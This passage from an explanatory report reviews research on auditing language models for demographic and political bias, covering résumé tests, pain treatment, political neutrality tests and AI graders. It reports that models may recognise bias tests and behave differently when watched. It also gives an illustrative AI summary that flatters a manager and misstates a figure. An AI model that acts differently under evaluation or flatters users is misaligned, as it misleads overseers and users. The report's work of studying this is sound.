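Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but a single model represents the whole period before 2024. Findings by Gaebler and colleagues also complicate this explanation. They also tested a version of GPT-3.5, which rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and White applicants. They asked for ratings of full teaching applications, whereas Gao and colleagues asked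 for yes-or-no decisions on short profiles. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

Results for the other seven models that Gaebler and colleagues tested were mostly in the same direction. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

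Vohra and Ravikiran cite three studies from 2024 in which models marked down minority applicants when judging them one at a time. In a fourth study from that year, models favoured some groups when comparing candidates but penalised them when setting salaries. These studies used different models, files, names and questions, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered.

### Realistic context can bring bias out

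In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the context while keeping the résumés and models the same. They first gave the models a simple request to screen a candidate, with one of four instructions not to discriminate. The gaps were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

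With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for an open model from the French company Mistral grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

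The models' explanations did not help reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its written reasoning, which contained ordinary comments about skills and experience.

Even these tests didn't include everything that real screening does, and they usually left out the full job description. A vendor that tests its model with a bare prompt may therefore get a clean result that doesn't hold once a customer adds its own text.

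### Does the format of the question decide the result?

Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggested another reason for the conflicting results. Lukk gave models invented appeals for charitable aid under different names. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when ranking several side by side. If this pattern is general, much of the disagreement between studies would come from how the researchers asked the question.

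Vohra and Ravikiran tested this idea in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In each field they took 12 profiles and gave each one 40 different names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four, with ties allowed. Before collecting data, the researchers committed to their main question: whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring would reverse between rating and ranking.

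It didn't. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None remained significant after correction.

The ratings do suggest a small effect. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk reported, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The gap in lending was almost the same size. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that readers could see this as a small but consistent advantage for Black names, which seems a fair reading. When they let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring gap in those models nearly vanished.

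A non-significant result may only mean the study was too small, so the researchers also checked how large a gap their data could rule out. For ranking in hiring, their planned sample was too small for this, so they collected more data. They could then rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places. The largest ranking penalty Lukk had found was 0.067 places, for Asian names. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to detect or rule out a penalty of that size.

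Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, that was about twice the largest group effect (0.094 against 0.049), but the estimates are uncertain enough that the two effects could be equal. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically could therefore give candidates whose names come first an advantage as large as any racial gap in this study.

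Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule that assigned names to profiles had given those names weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. Matched-input tests are meant to prevent this mistake, so auditors should check the matching again in every subset they analyse.

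The researchers list other limits. Names were the only cue, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. The study used only twelve invented profiles per field, and its five models can't represent all models. The instructions permitted ties, so the results don't show what happens when a model has to put identical candidates in order. The prompts were also short, much like the bare requests with which Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias.

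### When the model recognises the test

A request containing four identical résumés under four names looks unusual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had been given earlier and asked about the request's purpose, either offering a list of options or letting the model answer in its own words.

| What the four candidates looked like | Model ranked them all equal | Called it a fairness or bias test in its own words | Chose "fairness test" from a list |
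|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Profiles of different quality, races mixed | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Profiles of different quality, one group only | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The ties in the top row may just reflect identical qualifications, since models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. The models could instead be recognizing a test of racial bias and declaring a tie to hide their preferences. Either way, the obvious version of the test reveals no preferences, and the researchers relied on the mixed profiles for all their ranking results. The results in the last column also depend heavily on the follow-up question. When the list offered "fairness test" as an answer, models chose it for about three-quarters of the requests in the bottom row, which compared no groups.

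Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Lukk found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised, which would make sense if models behave better when a test is obvious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence, including a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's behaviour because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. Until researchers settle the question, auditors are safer using disguised tests.

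### Four ways to signal the same group

A prompt can signal a user's race or gender in ways other than a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million prompts. The researchers chose requests for advice on health, pay or the law for which the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

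They also asked the models to guess each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often the model guessed "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Example | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stored note that the user is a Black man | 99% | 99% |
| Dialect | The question rewritten in African American English | 15% | 10% |
| First name | A stored note that the user is called Tyrone | 5–11% | 9–36% |
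| Earlier conversation | A past chat with a Black user, such as one about converting a Cadillac to electric power | under 2% | under 2% |

The names were recognised much less often than in the study by Gaebler and colleagues, whose files had surnames as well as first names. That may explain part of the difference. A weak cue can hide bias. If a model scores people it identifies as Black 5 points lower but recognises only a fifth of the names, the measured gap will be about 1 point.

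The researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question from the answer given without a cue, then calculated how closely these shifts correlated across questions. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group, and about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same kind of cue. Changing the kind of cue therefore altered the pattern of answers more than changing the user's race did.

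A correlation of 0.98 doesn't prove equal treatment. If a model advised every Black user to ask for $2,000 less than a White user with the same job offer, the correlation would be a perfect 1, because it ignores any constant difference. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for the two races. They had nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, at least one cue showed Black users doing better while another showed them doing worse, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. An auditor who used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap in 32% of cases. (The majority could also be wrong.)

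Adding a cue also changes other features of the prompt. Rewriting a question in dialect alters its grammar and reading level, and including a past conversation makes the prompt longer. OLMo 2 never classified a user who wrote in African American English as Black, yet it showed the largest gaps of any model on that cue. The gaps apparently came from the style of the writing. The cause matters for fixing the problem, but a Black user who writes that way gets different advice either way.

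The dialect test compared African American English with standard English, which isn't a specifically White dialect. Every answer was a yes, a no or a single number, so the study can't show whether longer answers would differ in tone. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users would give and reporting each result separately. Pooling the results could make opposite gaps cancel out.

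### Pain treatment

American clinicians tend to give Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model that learned from medical writing might do the same. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 responses from 17 models to 56 invented cases, 50 of them written by a clinical expert. They gave each patient one of four races and one of two sexes, either stated outright or implied by a name.

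None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. In the expert's cases, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain. In a smaller first study with six cases, the researchers couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Six differences were still significant after a narrower correction within a single model, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often than it did for the White man used for comparison.

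Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the same prompt. One model gave a different pain rating in 35% of repeat pairs. An auditor who didn't know this *noise floor* might mistake random variation in the ratings for an effect of changing the patient's race.

One of the models tested, Gemma 3, seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were similar to everyone else's. The researchers didn't test this formally, so they treat it as a lead to follow up, but if they had used only Greg Baker's name, they might have reported a bias against White men.

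An experiment can also miss bias if the input already contains the answer. In a pilot study, the case notes included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time, so their ratings could not have shown any bias.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. A copy of Gemma 3 on a commercial service recommended it about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own machine. The two copies also ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause. If a hospital audits one copy of a model, the result may not hold for another copy.

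The researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and they asked for short answers in a fixed format. Long clinical notes might bring out bias that these cases didn't.

### Nearly two billion data points

Auditors can change the names of countries and companies as well as those of people. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They tested 16 openly available models in English, Russian and Chinese on the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

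Researchers had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a blank for the name. In one sentence, a country publishes an ambitious plan, but partners who try to check its funding claims find them unsupported. The right label is "not credible", whichever country fills the blank. This gives the auditor ground truth, which most tests with résumés lack. If the label becomes more favourable when the country is Sweden, the model is relying on Sweden's reputation instead of the sentence.

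The score for a name starts with the model's probabilities for each label, weighted by how favourable the label is. The researchers subtract the average for all names in the same sentence, divide by the standard deviation across names, and then average the results over all the sentences. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Models generally treated left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones, and Western countries and companies more favourably than those of the Global South. Prompts in Chinese or Russian made the bias smaller but didn't reverse it. (Testing whether a model's written answers lean politically requires different methods, such as paired political prompts.)

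Averages across tasks can mislead here too. Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average on the one about breaches of international law.

Because the sentences were artificial, the researchers repeated the test with real text, including news articles and social media posts. For the two versions of Llama 3 they highlight, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the artificial sentences didn't cause the pattern, although GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real text to remove distracting details.

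The scores are hard to interpret despite the huge sample. Dividing by the standard deviation shows how a name compares with other names, but it hides how often the model gets the label wrong. If the model's probabilities barely change from one country to another, even a trivial shift can produce a large score. The researchers say the scores may reflect general knowledge about the world as well as unfairness. They left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini, mainly because of the cost.

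### What a result allows an auditor to say

A matched-input test supports a claim about one system, asked one question in one format, with one set of cues and base cases. Suppose the insurer's auditor sends 500 résumés through the screener under several names per group and finds no difference in interview rates, with a confidence interval from −1 to +1 percentage points. The auditor can report that changing the name altered the rate by no more than about one point for that prompt and model version. Calling the screener unbiased would be a much larger claim than this test supports. Lukk similarly warns that a low bias score on *FairFund-Bench* doesn't guarantee fair allocation.

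The claim is most useful if the test matches real use. The auditor should send the insurer's own prompt, including its company description, to the model version the insurer runs, and repeat the test when either changes. The auditor should also try other cues that appear in real applications, such as membership of a Black alumni association.

Removing names before screening would guarantee equal results in a test that changes only names, but it might not solve the problem. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of 620 résumés and nine models, also found traces of ethnic background in the prose of résumés without names.

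The test can also miss a model that predicts the wrong thing. The hospital software predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. An auditor who changed only the race on a patient's record would have found nothing wrong, because race wasn't one of the software's inputs.

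## Testing open-ended answers for political and moral slant

The résumé experiments worked because two applicants who differ only in name should get the same answer. Political requests rarely come in such pairs. If one user asks a language model for an essay in favour of tighter immigration limits and another asks for the case against them, the model should write two different essays, and there is no correct answer to compare either one with. An auditor can check the facts in each, but two accurate essays can still differ in which facts they include, how strong their arguments are and how respectful they are to the reader. These differences are most of what people mean by slant.

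Before calling either essay slanted, the auditor has to define neutrality, and the definition is itself a value judgement. (Federal memorandum M-26-04 requires neutrality from vendors but sets no pass mark for it.)

### Rival definitions of a neutral answer

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines a model as even-handed if it helps people on opposite sides of an issue equally well. Another definition is that people perceive no political lean in the model's answers. In 2025, Westwood and colleagues showed people AI answers and asked whether each one favoured Democrats or Republicans.

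In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a refusal may have no political slant and still be useless. They want answers that people on both sides approve of about equally and as strongly as possible. Other researchers compare a model's opinions with responses to a national survey, or its votes with those of real parties.

Each definition has a weakness that a poor model could exploit:

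| Definition | What the auditor measures | A poor model that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Whether opposing requests get equally good help | One that flatters every user |
| No perceived lean | Which party readers think an answer favours | One that refuses to discuss politics |
| Approval from both sides | Whether supporters and opponents of a policy both approve | One that tells both sides a comfortable falsehood |
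| Agreement with a population | How close the model's opinions are to survey results | One that repeats the majority's mistakes |
| Agreement with votes | Which parties the model votes with | One whose errors happen to match a party's votes |

The definitions can also conflict. Suppose 70% of a country supports the death penalty. A model that matches the population would mostly support it, while a model that treats requests equally would argue either side equally well. Stray and colleagues note that researchers who compare models with public opinion don't usually argue that average opinion is neutral, nor do those who use political quizzes usually argue that the zero point is.

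None of these definitions suits questions that evidence can answer. Stray and colleagues therefore tested questions such as whether to tax carbon and left out ones such as whether the climate is changing. An auditor should also separate the two kinds of question first, and check factual answers for accuracy instead.

### From questionnaires to ballots

Early audits gave models questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass, which places respondents on a political map based on how they respond to a few dozen statements. Most of these studies placed models left of centre. The method is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but few users ask a chatbot to pick one of four options. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's position could change when they reworded the prompt.

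The test procedure also affects results on moral questions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and family life, to four small open models. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gaps between a model's answers and a country's. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering, it was 0.022 from the American average if its answers were sampled repeatedly, but 0.188 away if it always produced its most likely words. The same model could therefore appear close to the United States or farther from it than any other country in the comparison.

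Close averages can also mislead, because a model can come close to people's average answers without reproducing the links between their opinions. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far the pattern of such links in each model's answers differed from the pattern in people's answers. No two human populations were more than 0.95 apart, but the Mistral model, in the set-up that best matched American averages, was 1.62 from the American pattern.

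Swiss voters decide on laws several times a year, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses these referendums to compare AI models' opinions with their decisions. Barmettler first gave 66 models Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that Swiss candidates complete before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to read the short official summaries of 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026 and vote yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so the study compared the other eight models' votes with the parties' recommendations.

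| Average over the eight models | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between how far right a party is and how much the models agree with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the left-wing SP, minus agreement with the centrist Die Mitte | +4 points | −22 points |

All eight models moved in the same direction. If each were equally likely to move either way, the probability of this would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

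Barmettler's main explanation is that models reject more proposals when given a specific bill, and left-wing parties tend to recommend change. Suppose a left-wing party backs 70 of 100 proposals and a right-wing party backs 45. A model that always votes no agrees with the left on 30 and the right on 55, so it looks right-wing even though its votes don't depend on what the proposals say. Grok and Mistral's model came close to this, voting yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general reluctance to change anything can't fully explain their shift.

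Another possibility is that the models remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48 referendums, many of them held before its training ended. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release, but few votes were recent enough to check. Memory could also explain the move to the centre if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, although Barmettler argues that it could not.

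The contrast between abstract principles and concrete decisions is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. One Smartvote question makes a fairly concrete proposal, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire and the referendums also covered different subjects and used different answer scales, and only the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against. The study does show that a model's score on one questionnaire is a poor guide to what it will favour elsewhere. Votes also varied by language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half.

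Tests based on real votes don't always find that models are centrist. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models' votes matched those of left-wing and centrist parties more closely than those of conservative ones. But these were mostly small, older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the difference from the Swiss result could come from the models, the countries or the motions. In the Dutch test, the models were near the centre-left on economics but closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties on social questions, a difference that a single left-right score would have hidden.

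### Prompts that people might type

Röttger and colleagues later built IssueBench, a set of writing requests based on real chat logs. They took templates such as "Write an essay about X", replaced X with an issue and sometimes an opinion about it, and had a language model judge the stance of each full answer. These requests are much closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but the words that replace X can be slanted.

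In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested how much difference that makes. Chalkidis extended the templates to requests for information and for opinions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write a second set of prompts modelled on real ones. Each set had 2,700 prompts on six topics. Three human annotators ranked Claude's prompts about as realistic as real ones, and the templated prompts less realistic.

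Three other language models then rated GPT 5.4 mini's answers on a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. For prompts meant to favour neither side, the average lean was 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with Claude's prompts. When the prompts asked for information on climate change, the answers leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action with templates and 0.39 with Claude's prompts. The template's "neutral" phrase, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", implies that the problem needs a response.

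The smaller figure may not be accurate either. Claude's prompts may lead to more cautious answers, and on climate change an accurate answer may fall on one side of the scale. Chalkidis also tested only two models. But an auditor who reported only the templated result would have attributed the whole lean to the model, when part of it came from the auditor's own wording.

Requests for persuasive writing need separate treatment because their scores mostly measure whether the model does as the user asks. When the writing prompts supported urgent climate action, GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.98 with either set of prompts, almost the end of the scale.

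Users' questions can also contain loaded words. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, for example with "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The seven models with downloadable weights switched sides between versions in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2%. On multiple-choice questions, however, the closed models ranged from less than 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna.

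Building an assumption into the question shifted answers by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the vocabulary. When the researchers told models about the user's politics, answers to conservative and liberal users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since loaded terms are not exact synonyms and mentioning strained hospitals makes a question partly about hospitals.

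As with names and dialect, a model's response to one signal doesn't reliably predict its response to another. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by giving them either the user's opinion or a description of the user's political group. The models that shifted most in response to opinions were not reliably the ones that shifted most in response to group labels.

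These results show a gap in the equal-treatment definition. A model that agrees warmly with every user treats opposing users the same way, yet it leaves each of them more convinced of their own view. Auditors who care about this effect have to measure flattery separately.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI counts flattery as a form of bias. For the test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to charged conservative. On the Mexican border, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

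The researchers next wrote reference answers that followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They used these to refine the instructions for a model grader, GPT-5 thinking, which gives each answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grader looks for five faults:

- *user invalidation*, or dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes;
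- *user escalation*, or amplifying the slant of the question;
- *personal political expression*, or presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- *asymmetric coverage*, or neglecting legitimate viewpoints when the user did not ask for only one side;
- *political refusal*, or declining to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Even the reference answers scored above zero. Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

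OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be more informative, because most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic published its own test a month later. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request, written from opposing political positions. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: whether both answers in a pair are similarly helpful, deep and well supported (*even-handedness*), the share of answers that acknowledge *opposing perspectives*, and the share that are *refusals*.

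In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic ran its own models with instructions to be even-handed in the system prompt, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. The company acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect the prompt.

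All of these models are now out of date. Anthropic still includes political tests in its system cards, but the summaries at the front give readers little to compare. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in a group of areas that included bias and integrity. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about two pages on political even-handedness, but in the summary Anthropic calls the safeguard results as a whole "mixed" and gives no separate political score. Newer scores can be compared with the 2025 ones only if Anthropic has kept the same prompts, grader and pass mark.

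### One pair of requests on a scoring sheet

Suppose an auditor asks a model for two short persuasive essays, one arguing that a state should raise its minimum wage to $20 and one arguing that it should not. The essay in favour has three developed paragraphs, cites two studies and mentions no objections. The essay against has four bullet points and no studies, and it opens and closes by reminding the reader that many economists disagree. On Anthropic's three measures, the sheet might look like this:

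| Question | Essay for the increase | Essay against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | No | No | 0 of 2 refused |
| Did it acknowledge the other side? | No | Yes, twice | 1 of 2 did |
| How deep is the argument? | Three paragraphs | Four bullet points | Unequal |
| How strong is the evidence? | Two studies | None | Unequal |
| Is the pair even-handed? | | | No |

The model acknowledged the other side in the essay for only one of the two users, which is evidence of slant. Counted across both users, it did so in half of its answers, which would be higher than the 46% that put Opus 4.1 at the top of Anthropic's comparison. An auditor should therefore report this measure separately for each side.

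OpenAI's five axes might miss this slant because the grader scores one answer at a time, and the slant appears only when someone compares the two essays. Each of these users asked for a one-sided essay, so the grader would not count asymmetric coverage as a fault in either. Anthropic's pairs, however, reveal less about a model that answers neutral questions with its own opinions, which OpenAI's axes are designed to catch.

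An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side received the worse answers. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, so about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed. Suppose the conservative request got the worse answer in 55 of them and the liberal request in 26. The formula for matched pairs gives z = (55 − 26)/√81, or 3.2, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. If the split were 41 to 40, the same 94% would point to careless answers with no political slant.

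### Can one language model grade another?

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people.

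These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass. The six tested models were even-handed in about 90% of pairs on average. Two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

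Corrected for chance, 92% agreement becomes 0.56 and 94% becomes 0.67. The human raters' figure would be 0.17 if they saw a similar mix of pairs, which would mean that people barely agreed on what even-handedness is. In that case, a grader may be consistent because it steadily applies one interpretation, which other people may reasonably reject.

Agreement between the two graders shows that they judge answers similarly, but both may be judging slant incorrectly. Any two AI graders may miss the same problems, and these two also followed the same written instructions. If both treat a calm, professional tone as a sign of fairness, both will pass a one-sided answer written in that tone.

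The graders interpreted the instructions differently in some cases. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the widest gap concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer only said that the issue was complex or one essay was clearly more persuasive than the other. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to what a user would want, but Llama 4's score of 66% depends on it. Across the six models, the even-handedness scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86, but with so few models, a single outlier such as Llama 4 can account for much of that.

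Graders also agree less when the judgement is harder. Fu and colleagues used three model judges, whose rankings of the answers' basic political lean correlated at 0.91 or higher. When the judges scored how far an answer had moved after a user revealed both an identity and an opinion, the correlation between pairs of judges fell to between 0.38 and 0.76. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the share of free-text answer pairs from the downloadable models that switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. By every judge's scoring, though, loaded wording moved answers in the expected direction. An auditor could rely on that finding but should report the size of the effect as a range.

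The best remedy is to compare the AI graders' scores with human ratings. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues rated 200 answers themselves and found that the graders' median score was within one point of the human consensus 95% of the time and on the same side of the issue 80.5% of the time. A stronger check would use raters from across the political spectrum, since members of one research team may share a lean with each other and with the model.

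Both companies also graded their models with models of their own. OpenAI wrote the rules, trained its models to follow them, wrote the test and supplied the grader, so a good score mainly shows that the models meet OpenAI's standard. Anthropic had rewarded Claude in training for answers that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi objected that most of that model's system card consists of "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision.

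Self-graded results may still be accurate. Anthropic's grader placed two competitors above both Claude models, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with another grader. Stray and colleagues call the companies' tests proprietary, but Anthropic's is not. Chalkidis avoided the conflict of interest by choosing judges from three developers, none of which had made the models under test.

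### Asking people on both sides

Stray and colleagues used human graders. They chose 20 disputed US policies, such as gun control and school vouchers, and took ten questions on each from real Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered all 200 as they normally would. GPT 5.4 also wrote three special versions: one for each side, and a *balanced* answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

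The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer per issue without knowing which model wrote it, and rated each answer on seven statements. That produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use replies to the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale on which 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

One way to pick the most neutral answer to a question is to first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval is chosen.

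| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

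The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues. People approved of it only slightly less than of an answer that took their own side. For four of the five models, liberals approved of the normal answers more than conservatives did. All the models' answers got less approval when the question was charged.

An auditor looking only for a lean would rate Grok's normal answers as highly as the balanced ones, because the gap between liberals and conservatives is 0.01 in both cases, even though both groups liked the balanced answers better. Grok's small average gap also hides larger gaps on individual issues. Its answers pleased liberals more on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives more on others, such as deportation.

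Balanced answers did not satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who holds that view will see equal paragraphs for each side as a distortion, and changing their length will not help.

High approval also doesn't make an answer true. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy opponents may make a model more accurate, since opponents have a reason to object to errors, but the researchers did not test this. They studied single answers in one country, on questions they had chosen because facts alone don't settle them.

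Some participants disliked answers that applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which they found dehumanising. No comparison of left and right would detect this, because a model could argue both sides in those terms and get a perfect score for balance while leaving out everyone who thinks the question is one of duty.

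## Checking AI-written analysis against its sources

An auditor can look up whether the figures in an essay on immigration are right, but not whether the essay is fair. Auditors can also check a summary against the original document, and an answer against the correct one if the question has one.

### Tracing one paragraph

Suppose the insurer spent three months phoning customers within a day of a claim, at two of its 40 branches. The staff who ran the trial reported that complaints fell from 80 to 60 per 1,000 claims and that settling a claim took 12 days instead of 10. They added that the time of year might explain part of the fall in complaints. A manager who likes the idea asks a language model to summarise the trial report for the board, and gets this:

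> Calling customers within a day of a claim reduces complaints by 33%, from 80 to 60 per 1,000. Customers rated the calls 4.6 out of 5. A 2024 study by Harlow found the same effect in Canada. As you suspected, every branch should adopt the calls.

The auditor splits the paragraph into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, and looks for the evidence behind each.

| Claim | What the auditor finds | Problem |
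|---|---|---|
| Complaints fell from 80 to 60 per 1,000 | The trial report has the same figures | None |
| That is a fall of 33% | 20/80 is 25% | Miscalculation |
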